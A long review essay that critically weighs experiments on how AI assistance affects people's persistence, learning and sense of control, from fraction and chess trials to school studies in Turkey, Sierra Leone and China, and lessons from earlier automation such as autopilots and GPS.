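
Experiments can avoid reverse causation by randomly assigning who uses AI. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) asked 462 American adults to write a short career summary for LinkedIn. Some wrote alone, while others had one of three AI assistants that suggested the next words: a standard one, one that wrote in an active first-person style, and one that wrote in a formal, passive style. Before and after the task, everyone answered four questions about how much control they had over their lives, on a scale from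 1 to 5.

The experiment found no significant difference in locus of control between people who wrote alone and those who had any of the assistants, although the paper's title suggests that AI changed it. The main difference was between employed people, who moved 0.05 points towards an internal locus, and people without jobs, who moved 0.03 points towards an external one. Fu and colleagues also report a larger gap between these two groups' averages, a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.58). That figure seems to describe only one of the four writing conditions, since the overall numbers give a d of about 0.2.

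Even this difference is hard to interpret, because the study did not randomly assign people to be unemployed. Someone who has just lost a job may find writing about their career discouraging, with or without AI. Employed participants also relied on the assistants more, accepting suggestions for 55% of their text on average, compared with 47% among the others. If reliance made people feel less in control, we would expect the opposite pattern. But a survey that took about nine minutes could hardly detect an effect that develops over years.

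In *I'm Not as Good as AI* (2026), 148 Chinese students wrote a short essay with AI. A randomly chosen half also got prompts to plan their work, check the AI's claims and reflect on what they understood. Afterwards, these students were less anxious than the others (b = −0.68) and more confident in their academic ability (b = 0.40), where b is the estimated difference between the groups on each scale. Because both groups used AI, the experiment can't show whether AI itself raises or lowers confidence. It does suggest that teachers can influence how students feel about their abilities while using AI, at least for the length of a lesson.

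The other study, *Teaching Students How to Effectively Interact with LLMs at University*, followed 12 undergraduates through a semester of guided practice with several AI models. Surveys, group discussions and weekly observations suggested that the students came to see themselves as the main cause of what they achieved with AI, which is the opposite of learned helplessness. But the study was small and had no comparison group. The students had also just spent a term learning that they should be in charge, so their answers may reflect what they knew their teachers hoped to hear.

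All of these studies asked people how capable or in control they felt. The original learned helplessness experiments instead gave dogs and students a problem they could solve and recorded whether they tried. The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to that method, because they recorded what people did after the assistant was gone.

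## Whether people give up sooner once AI is taken away

Emil gave up on his game at the first error after he lost his assistant. Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce that situation in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026, revised in October). In all three, people who had just used AI solved fewer problems without it than people who had worked alone from the start. They also skipped more problems, but the evidence for that is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

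### The three experiments

The first two experiments used fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. People in the AI group had a chat panel beside each problem. The assistant already had the problem's text, so they could get the answer just by asking. The researchers removed the panel for the last three problems and measured persistence by the share of these that people skipped. They had said at the start that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

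The third experiment used reading questions. Each question presented two short texts, for instance on whether extra highway lanes relieve congestion, and asked how one writer would respond to the other. The AI group answered five questions with an assistant and then three without. The table gives the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | Recruits | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
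|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in Experiment 2 was not statistically significant. The others were.

The measures of solving and skipping overlap because the team counted a skip as a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, extra skips account for 9 points of the 17-point gap in problems solved, and extra mistakes account for the other 8. The gaps in the other two experiments also split roughly in half. Some of the drop in "performance" therefore comes from people attempting fewer problems, although they probably skipped the ones they were most likely to get wrong.

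### Who stayed in the comparison

Before comparing groups, researchers running online studies usually drop participants who click through without trying. Experiment 1 had no test before the assistant appeared, so the team had to screen people by their work during the experiment, when one group could get answers from an AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. People who couldn't do fractions, or didn't try, were much more likely to stay in the sample if they had AI.

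This difference in dropout could account for nearly the whole result. If both groups started with the same proportion of weak participants, the AI group kept about 44 who would have dropped out of the control group. If those 44 solved 10% of the final problems and the other 141 did as well as the control group, the AI group would average 59%, close to the actual 57%, even if AI had no effect on anyone.

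Experiment 2 fixed this by giving everyone three warm-up problems to do alone, before they learned which group they were in, and using these problems to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping from 9 to 3, though other changes to the design may explain part of that. Liu and colleagues also compared only the people who had solved all three warm-up problems, about 140 in each group. The AI users among them still solved fewer of the final problems, 78% compared with 85%. They skipped 7%, compared with 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.47).

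For fractions, there is decent evidence that people score a little lower after using AI, but not much that they give up sooner. The claim about persistence depends heavily on the reading experiment, where the numbers are small. The 85 people in its AI group skipped about 20 of their combined 255 final questions, while the control group skipped two or three. When the team left out the two AI users with the lowest scores, the AI group's skip rate fell from 8% to 6%. That was still significantly higher than the control group's rate, but since two people can change the figure that much, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The Live Science headline *10 minutes is all it takes*, about AI eroding people's motivation, is too confident.

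### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In Liu and colleagues' AI group, 61% had asked the assistant for answers, 27% had asked for hints and 12% had not used it. The drop came mainly from those who had asked for answers, so asking for hints appears safe.

But people chose how to use the assistant. Nora, who is comfortable with fractions and enjoys them, might ask for a hint because that is all she needs, and then solve the last three problems herself. Emil, who finds fractions dull, might ask for answers and then skip those problems once the assistant is gone. Each might have done the same on those problems without ever having had an assistant. Warm-up scores can help match people by ability, but three easy problems are a weak measure of how much someone cares.

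Testing whether hints are safer requires randomly assigning people to use AI in different ways. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 704 people practising fractions. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. Between problems, some participants got feedback on how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their skill. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving later test problems alone by about half (1.51). For example, someone who would have requested 50% of the practice answers would now request 32%, and someone who would have got 60% of the test right would get 69%.

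This is better evidence than the 61–27–12 split because the feedback was assigned at random. But the feedback also prompted people to think about whether they understood the problems ahead, which could have raised their scores even if they had kept asking for answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hints. Maier and colleagues measured scores and requests for help, so they can't show whether the feedback made anyone less likely to give up.

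They also tried rewarding effort. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no AI or only general guidance, five if they had used an intermediate result, and one if they had requested the whole answer. The reward had no detectable effect on requests or test scores, so telling people how their AI use affected them apparently helped more than giving them fewer points for it.

AI raises later scores in some tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates at Middlebury College studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. Those who had AI did better on an unaided test right afterwards and somewhat better a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, though here too the students chose how to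 use it.

This result probably differs from those of the fraction experiments because the AI replaced a different kind of work. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and the test was about the topic. In the fraction experiments, AI did the calculations that participants then had to do themselves on the test. If an assistant works out Nora's fractions, she loses maths practice, but if it tidies up her history essay, she may have more time to learn the history.

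### Other explanations for the gap

The control group had more practice, having worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems alone before the final three. The first of those three was identical to one they had already tried, and the second contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. In the reading experiment, too, the final questions closely resembled the earlier ones. Practice alone could therefore explain the AI group's lower scores. People who spent those ten minutes watching television might have scored the same, and that would not show that television had damaged their ability to work independently. Lost practice is still a fair concern for a child who uses AI for all her homework.

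Lack of practice could also lead to some skipping, since people have more reason to skip what they find hard. Researchers could separate this from a weaker willingness to work by testing people on something unrelated to what the AI did for them. Eisenberger's experiment with college students, which didn't involve AI, used unrelated tasks, since practice at anagrams would hardly help anyone with visual puzzles. Liu and colleagues, however, tested people on the same kind of task throughout.

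The instructions also differed. In Experiment 2, the researchers urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the assistant however they liked, including for answers and solutions. People in the control group may have concluded that the study was about effort, and people in the AI group that it was about using a tool, which could explain some of the skipping. The instructions could also explain some of the wrong answers, because a problem like (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) is considerably harder without pen and paper.

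Neither group's pay depended on the score. That shared condition can't by itself produce a difference between the groups, but it can make a small difference in mood look important. Mild annoyance is enough to make someone skip a problem when skipping doesn't reduce their pay, but the same person may do the problem if it's worth money.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what happens when people are paid for performance. The researchers gave 124 American graduates logic puzzles, each with six objects to put in order and five clues. Participants worked alone for up to eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which some could click for help, and then alone again. Each click revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 to 18 cents, and the researchers randomly set the price of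 a click at either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

After the help ended, all the groups placed the objects about equally accurately. But people who had been offered the cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those offered the expensive help. They seem to have learned less and made up for it by working longer rather than giving up. The bonus may be the reason, though the study differed from the fraction experiments in other ways. The help came in small pieces, which would be less tempting than a chatbot that solves the whole puzzle for free. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, and Wu and colleagues did not measure skipping.

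Suddenly losing the assistant more plausibly explains why people skipped problems than why they made mistakes. Participants knew that ChatGPT would be missing for "some problems", so they might reasonably have skipped one in the hope that it would be back for the next. Others may just have been irritated. flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI* argues that the experiments show a reaction to the withdrawal of a reliable reward, which psychologists would once have called extinction. People may give up out of frustration at such a loss without having become any lazier.

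Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In Experiments 2 and 3, the control group had a panel of tips that vanished at the same point as the AI, so a change in the screen doesn't explain the results. But the control group lost much less than the AI group did. In Experiment 2, the tips were worked solutions to the warm-up problems, which everyone had already read. A fairer comparison might give some people a human helper who solves everything, as the AI did, and then leaves the room.

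The study tested people immediately after the AI was taken away, so irritation is hard to distinguish from a lasting change. Irritation should mostly fade by the next morning, but someone who missed the practice will still lack it. If AI users returned a day later and attempted as many problems as the control group but made more mistakes, lost practice would be the better explanation. If they still skipped more problems, even on an unrelated task with money at stake, the claim that AI reduces persistence would be much stronger.

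### Boredom and the habit of asking

Other researchers have asked people how they feel about working without AI after using it. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and colleagues with about 3,500 people. Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second without it, while others did both alone. Braun reports that when people switched from using AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation, or interest in a task for its own sake, fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. The researchers think people felt less connected to their work because they hadn't been fully in charge of it.

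Lack of practice doesn't explain boredom well, so these experiments provide evidence that the fraction problems couldn't. But an 11% decline is only about half a point for someone who would otherwise have answered 5 on a seven-point scale, and bored people often finish their work anyway. The second task may also have seemed dull only by contrast with the first.

AI doesn't always make work less enjoyable either. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people rated their intrinsic motivation at 4.93 for creative work they had done alone and 4.08 for work they had done with AI. But the Middlebury students enjoyed learning more with AI. Perhaps people mind help more when the work is supposed to be their own.

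In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether people still choose to work alone when AI remains available. In one experiment with 592 Americans, one group had to do two short tasks with a chatbot, another did two alone, and a third filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone used it no less than the questionnaire group, so the difference seems to come from using AI rather than from working alone first.

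People who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer than people who didn't, yet those who had started with AI were less convinced that working alone was faster. This partly fits the idea that quick answers change how long people expect work to take, but Yu and colleagues found no significant change in how much effort people thought it would need. People may also have stuck with whatever they had just been using. Everyone could still get the task done, so choosing the chatbot here was not the same as giving up.

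### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, but only ten of them. The study asked heavy users in South Korea, including students, a developer and an English teacher, to go without chatbots for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Several put tasks off. One undergraduate gave up organising information she would normally have handed to a chatbot, and a graduate student decided her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English.

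The same undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. She had never done one without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and had little wish to learn because ChatGPT helped her so well. She was in nearly the same position as Emil, who also hadn't lost a skill. She held back partly because she couldn't do the work and partly because she saw no reason to start.

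Other participants coped better. Some turned to people for help and found them more useful than a chatbot. Several felt that the work they did alone was more their own, and some understood it better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves. Without a comparison group, the diaries can't show how much of the delay came from AI, since most people put off some work in any week. Oh and colleagues also selected people who already depended on chatbots. All of them knew they could use one again after four days, so putting off a tedious job that a chatbot would make quick may just have been sensible planning.

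## Whether students grow or stall over weeks and months of AI help

The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after they lost their assistant. Emil's habit of pasting in error messages took months to form. A student who uses AI for a whole term also has time to notice that she isn't learning much and change how she uses it. Trials that run for weeks and then test students without AI can detect both kinds of change. Some have found that AI held students back, and others that it helped them.

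### Twelve weeks of chess

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reports a 12-week trial with chess club members. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, writes that the 216 participants all had at least a year of training and that about half were 18 or younger. They earned $10 for taking part and could win bonuses of up to $150.

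Everyone kept their usual lessons with a coach and also played training games against a chess program set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted every player at critical moments that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or explained the better one. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they moved, along with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

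After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% on tests without AI help, and players with it by 30%. The two groups' final scores were proportionally closer, since two players who both started on 50 points would have finished on 82 and 65. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the team tested the players again some weeks later and still found a difference, so irritation at losing the button is unlikely to explain it.

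Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times, or once every three or four moves, by week 12. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that the harm came from requests about positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. The idea of scaffolding predicts this, but players chose when to press the button, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. The button also improved results in training games at first, but by the end players without it had caught up, even though it was revealing so many of the other players' moves.

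The players knew the button had drawbacks. One said it "won't win me games against humans later on", and many said it made the training less rewarding. When asked what they would want in future training, 40% of the button group chose no tips at all, the most popular answer.

They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group. This is better evidence about persistence than whether someone skips a fraction problem, because it reflects how people chose to spend their time over three months. It also accounts for part of the gap in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced it from 64% to about 49%. The rest of the drop, to 30%, would have to come from what players did during the games.

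The button reduced learning as much for strong players as for beginners. It reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar players without the button.

Poulidis and his co-authors blame the harm on players' control over when they got help. But only the button revealed a move before the player had tried one, so the trial doesn't show whether the harm came from choosing when to get help or from getting the answer. A third group, shown moves at times set by the program, would have separated these two explanations.

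The trial also had no randomly assigned group without AI. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members who didn't join, but people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training probably try harder anyway. Players with the button still improved, though more slowly than they could have.

### Answers and hints in Turkish schools

An earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors in Turkish high schools did vary the kind of help. Some of the 839 students practised maths with plain GPT-4, which would solve problems on request. Others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a third group had no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI in the same 90-minute session.

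*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports that students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the third group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the hints scored 127% higher than the third group in practice and about the same on the exam.

Students in both AI groups could ask for help whenever they liked, and only those who could get answers did worse. Together with the chess trial, this suggests that giving students ready answers does more harm than letting them choose when to get help. Hints more than doubled practice scores, but the students who got them ended up knowing no more maths than classmates who had worked without AI. Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have seemed to work very well.

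The loss from plain GPT-4 was real but modest. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. That is about five points on a 100-point exam. For comparison, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past about eight of the others.

### Learning more with an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes found a learning gain among Middlebury students given ordinary ChatGPT, even though nothing stopped it from writing the whole essay. The 211 undergraduates in the study had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write about it. In the July 2026 version of the paper, students with access to AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and kept about three quarters of their lead in percentage points a week later. In the October revision, the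 immediate gain is 0.28 SD, but only 54% of the percentage-point lead lasted. The gain after a week, 0.21 SD, also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

These differences are small in absolute terms. Students with AI got about 0.4 more questions right on each test, out of five the first time and ten the second. Some had broken the rules of the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted it, the immediate gain fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody was found breaking the rules on the second test a week later, so that result is probably more trustworthy.

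Students with AI rated their enjoyment at about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for those without it, but the chess players found that help spoiled some of the fun. A likely reason is that people join a chess club because they enjoy looking for the right move, whereas few people enjoy writing 500 words on carbon capture. An assistant that explains the hard parts of that task may come as a relief.

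In the chat logs, one student asked ChatGPT about the main technical challenges of gene editing, then which to tackle first, then how researchers might overcome it. Another pasted in the essay question, received a complete essay, edited it lightly and asked for a word count. A week later, students who had used ChatGPT only in the first way were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of those who had worked without AI, and students who had used it only in the second way were 0.24 standard deviations behind them.

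The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. A research assistant who read the logs put only 9% of AI users, about seven people, in the second group. In the July version, a language model had sorted the conversations and put 32% there, and those students were still 0.19 SD ahead on the later test. In both versions, though, these students handed in better essays with AI's help and then wrote unaided essays that were no better than anyone else's.

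Experiments that randomly assign people to use the same tool in different ways are more informative, and Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, steering students towards doing their own thinking raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of these four only required students to take notes. The largest effect came from giving engineering students a structured sequence of prompts. In the fifth experiment, students learned no more from a scaffolded programming tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students learning Esperanto to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

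People may learn fairly easily from experience how AI affects their learning. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3. The real effect was about 4. But accurate beliefs don't seem to be enough to make people stop using the help, since the chess players also judged the effect of their button fairly accurately and kept pressing it.

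### Lessons with a teacher in charge

In the most encouraging school trials, teachers organised the use of AI. De Simone and co-authors (2025) studied 759 secondary students in Nigeria, some of whom practised English after school with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot under a teacher's guidance. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, these students gained 0.24 SD on an English test taken without AI and 0.21 SD on the school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam result is especially useful because the exam was not designed around the programme. But some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of English with a teacher.

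A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone avoided that problem by using AI in ordinary maths lessons. It enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes built two of their four weekly lessons around Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks questions and breaks problems into steps. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. Teachers in the other classes had the same training but taught as usual.

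Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google makes Gemini, though an outside organisation wrote and scored the tests.

Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages, and only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get one. Copying an answer would have been difficult, and also awkward with a classmate at the same screen and a discussion afterward. The lessons also got students to use the tutor. About 69% used Gemini for the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, while the pupils in Tennessee who were offered Khanmigo largely ignored it. Emil might think more in a lesson like this than he does alone at home, without having become any keener to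 think.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The main evidence on effects beyond a year comes from a county in central China, where students chose whether to use AI and which tools to use. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months, as the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. It compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started.

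Six months after starting to use AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly exams, which they took without AI. The loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size of 24% for high school and 18% for university. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports a loss of about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

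About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than even the quickest students without AI, presumably because AI was doing it. These students account for most of the loss. AI users who took as long over their homework as non-users did about as well in exams, which supports the view that how students use AI matters more than whether they use it. But students who spend longer on homework than they need to are probably unusually conscientious, and that could explain their exam results. The slower users had no better grades to begin with, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

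The method also assumes that without AI, both groups' results would have changed in the same way. Suppose a boy gets his first smartphone and starts using it both to get homework answers and to play games until midnight. If his marks fall, the comparison attributes the whole fall to AI, including any part caused by the gaming.

The size of the losses makes this worry more serious. A 20% drop in monthly exam scores is 1.4 SD. Strömberg and colleagues explain that this figure looks large partly because averaging marks across seven to nine subjects narrows the spread between students, and that the usual single-subject measure would be about half as big. Even that would be several times the loss in Turkey. The students were still going to lessons, and the homework in the data was weekly work done mostly between Friday and Sunday. Handing that homework over to AI could plausibly lower exam scores,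 but a fifth is a large drop for it to cause alone. The students may have handed over their other studying too, or something else in their lives may have changed.

The two-year result needs particular caution because a child who starts today might not follow the same path. Students who had used AI for two years by June 2025 had started by the middle of 2023, when few people in the county used it and the tools were weaker, so they may have been unusual. The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or teachers were adapting.

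Strömberg and colleagues found that the best students lost the most. According to The Decoder, the top third lost 24% and the bottom third 16%. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, students who were already good at maths gained the most, and in the July version of the Middlebury paper, the weakest students gained very little. These results could all be explained if stronger students get more out of studying, since they would then gain more when AI helps them study and lose more when it does the studying for them. AI would widen the gap between students in the first case and narrow it in the second, but only because the stronger students would lose more.

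### Why the results differ

The studies asked rather different questions, as the table shows. All the results are from tests without AI.

| Setting | Help for the AI group | Comparison group | Time of test | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess clubs | Alerts and a button that revealed moves | Alerts only | After 12 weeks | Improved 30%, compared with 64% |
| Turkish maths | Answers on request | No AI | Same session | 17% lower |
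| Turkish maths | Hints on request | No AI | Same session | About the same |
| Middlebury essays | ChatGPT, used freely | No AI | A week later | 0.21 SD higher |
| Nigerian English | Copilot with a teacher | No AI | End of the programme | 0.24 SD higher |
| Sierra Leone maths | Gemini with a teacher | Usual lessons | End of the programme | 0.26 SD higher |
| Chinese schools (not randomised) | Any AI tool, used freely | Students who never started | Six months after starting | 20% lower |

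Students had very different incentives to take shortcuts. At Middlebury, they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, so they had a reason to learn the material. They also had to stay for at least 50 minutes of the hour-long session, so rushing gained them little free time. A Chinese student who finished her homework in half the time had more of her weekend free and also got a higher homework mark. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result concerns how much students learn in a fixed time. If AI helps a student learn 10% more per hour but leads her to study for 30% fewer hours, she learns about 23% less in total.

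The chess players used the button more over the 12 weeks, even though they liked chess, could earn bonuses and knew the button was bad for them. A 35-minute session would have observed them only while they were still using it fairly sparingly. The loss in China was also small in the first month. Strömberg and colleagues think students needed time to learn how to outsource homework with general-purpose tools, while the Turkish system came with the homework questions already loaded, so copying was easy from the first day. Short experiments may therefore miss harm that depends on habit.

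Testing students too early can also miss benefits. In 2023 Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions, some with an AI that generated code. The AI group did far better while it had the AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, it scored 61% and the others 63%. A week later it was somewhat better at modifying code, though the evidence for this is weak. The AI did these children no detectable harm and perhaps some good, and they were learning much the same thing as Nora and Emil.

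The results also depend on what each group was compared with. The chess players with the button were compared with people whose AI help may have been unusually good, so their poor results aren't evidence that they would have learned more without AI. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the alternative was an ordinary lesson. The same tablets might add much less in a school with excellent maths teachers, or in a home like Simo's daughter's.

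The advice to make students struggle first doesn't always hold. In a Berlin experiment that Contractor and Reyes include in their review, 334 university students studied passages from an economics textbook. Those who could consult an AI tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than those who had only the book. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 SD higher than the book-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. Students may benefit from getting an explanation immediately when they need it to follow the next page, whereas finding a move is the skill a chess player is trying to learn.

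Across the 14 other trials in the review, access to AI raised scores on unaided tests by an average of 0.19 SD. This is evidence against the idea that AI generally stops students from learning. But individual results ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.86 SD, and few of these trials had teenagers use a chatbot on their own for months, as many now do for homework.

Nearly all of this research measures what students know. The chess trial also recorded how many training games people played, a rare measure of persistence. None of the trials reports whether students later chose harder courses or started projects of their own, so they provide little evidence about ambition.

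### Children under twelve

There is very little evidence on children below secondary school. Of the 14 trials in that review, only the one by Kazemitabaar and colleagues included children as young as ten, and its 69 learners were spread across eight years of age, too few to show much about the youngest. Newer trials also mostly recruit teenagers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) covers 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), a trial in India registered in January, has the same age range and lasts eight or nine weeks.

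In a survey of more than 8,500 primary and secondary students in China, over 60% had used AI, and homework was a common use (Zou, 2026, *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*).

Records of what children do are more informative. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths program, to measure how long students spent on the kinds of problem that are easy to hand over to AI. This time fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. It did not detectably change among fifth graders, who are mostly ten or eleven.

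So in this program, at least, children of that age do not seem to have handed much of their maths to AI. Perhaps they had less access to it, or more adult supervision. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how outsourcing would affect them if they started. In China, students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24% on monthly exams, compared with 17% for those in grades 10 to 12. If the same pattern held for younger children, those in primary school would lose more from outsourcing than teenagers do. They might also gain more from a patient tutor, since a child who can't yet read well has few other ways to get unstuck when nobody is free to help. No trial has followed children from primary school for long enough to find out.

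## What earlier automation did to skill and initiative

AI chatbots are too new for anyone to have used one for decades, but people have used autopilots, calculators and, more recently, satellite navigation for much of their lives. Researchers have tested what some of these people can still do without the tools, but they know much less about whether the tools change what people try to do.

### The ironies of automation

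Engineers noticed the problem of lost practice long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how industrial plant designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operators whatever is too hard to automate. The operators' remaining job is usually to watch the system and take over when it fails.

An operator who only watches an automated process gets out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects until the output settles. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Because he takes over only when something has gone wrong, he needs more skill than usual at a time when lack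 of practice has left him with less.

Watching an automated system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions.

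Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of the first, who had run the plants by hand before they were automated. Classroom teaching would not replace that experience, because people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Similarly, if Emil's assistant fixes every easy bug but fails on a hard one, he will have to fix the hard one without having practised on the easy ones.

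"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly an argument, supported by scattered studies and examples. Besides its warnings, it suggests that operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. The most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

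Airline pilots are a good test of this argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising computers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. During about five hours of tests, mostly in a simulator, the researchers varied which automatic systems the pilots could use, scored their flying, and asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

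The 16 pilots' hand-flying had held up well. While approaching the airport area, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 2% of cases with the autopilot on and 10% with it off, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet only two of them ever practised with all the automatic flying aids switched off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. A flight computer normally keeps track of the plane's position and sets each new course. When the pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment, only one avoided every error the researchers were looking for. Seven misidentified the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the old equipment, but their serious mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

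The team then introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was false. Fifteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times.

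Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Airlines use flight computers partly to give pilots more time to follow the flight. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots use the time that way and keep their skills, while others think about something else. That would fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a person's skill depended on how much of her saved effort went into harder practice.

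But the pilots whose minds wandered may always have been worse navigators. Nobody tested these 16 before they began using flight computers, and the study had no comparison group that kept navigating by hand, so it can't show how much skill they lost. An older study makes some loss plausible. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues tested trained pilots after four months without flying and found that their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had declined considerably.

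If programming is similar, Nora could use an assistant for ten years and still write a simple loop easily but struggle to work out why a large program fails, a loss that a test of simple loops would not detect.

### Drivers and satellite navigation

Satellite navigation does much of the same work for drivers as the flight computer does for pilots. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. The researchers estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then asked them to find objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as trees and mountains. People could learn where the objects lay in relation to the landmarks or memorise which way to turn, but memorised turns stopped working when the researchers offered the same paths in new combinations.

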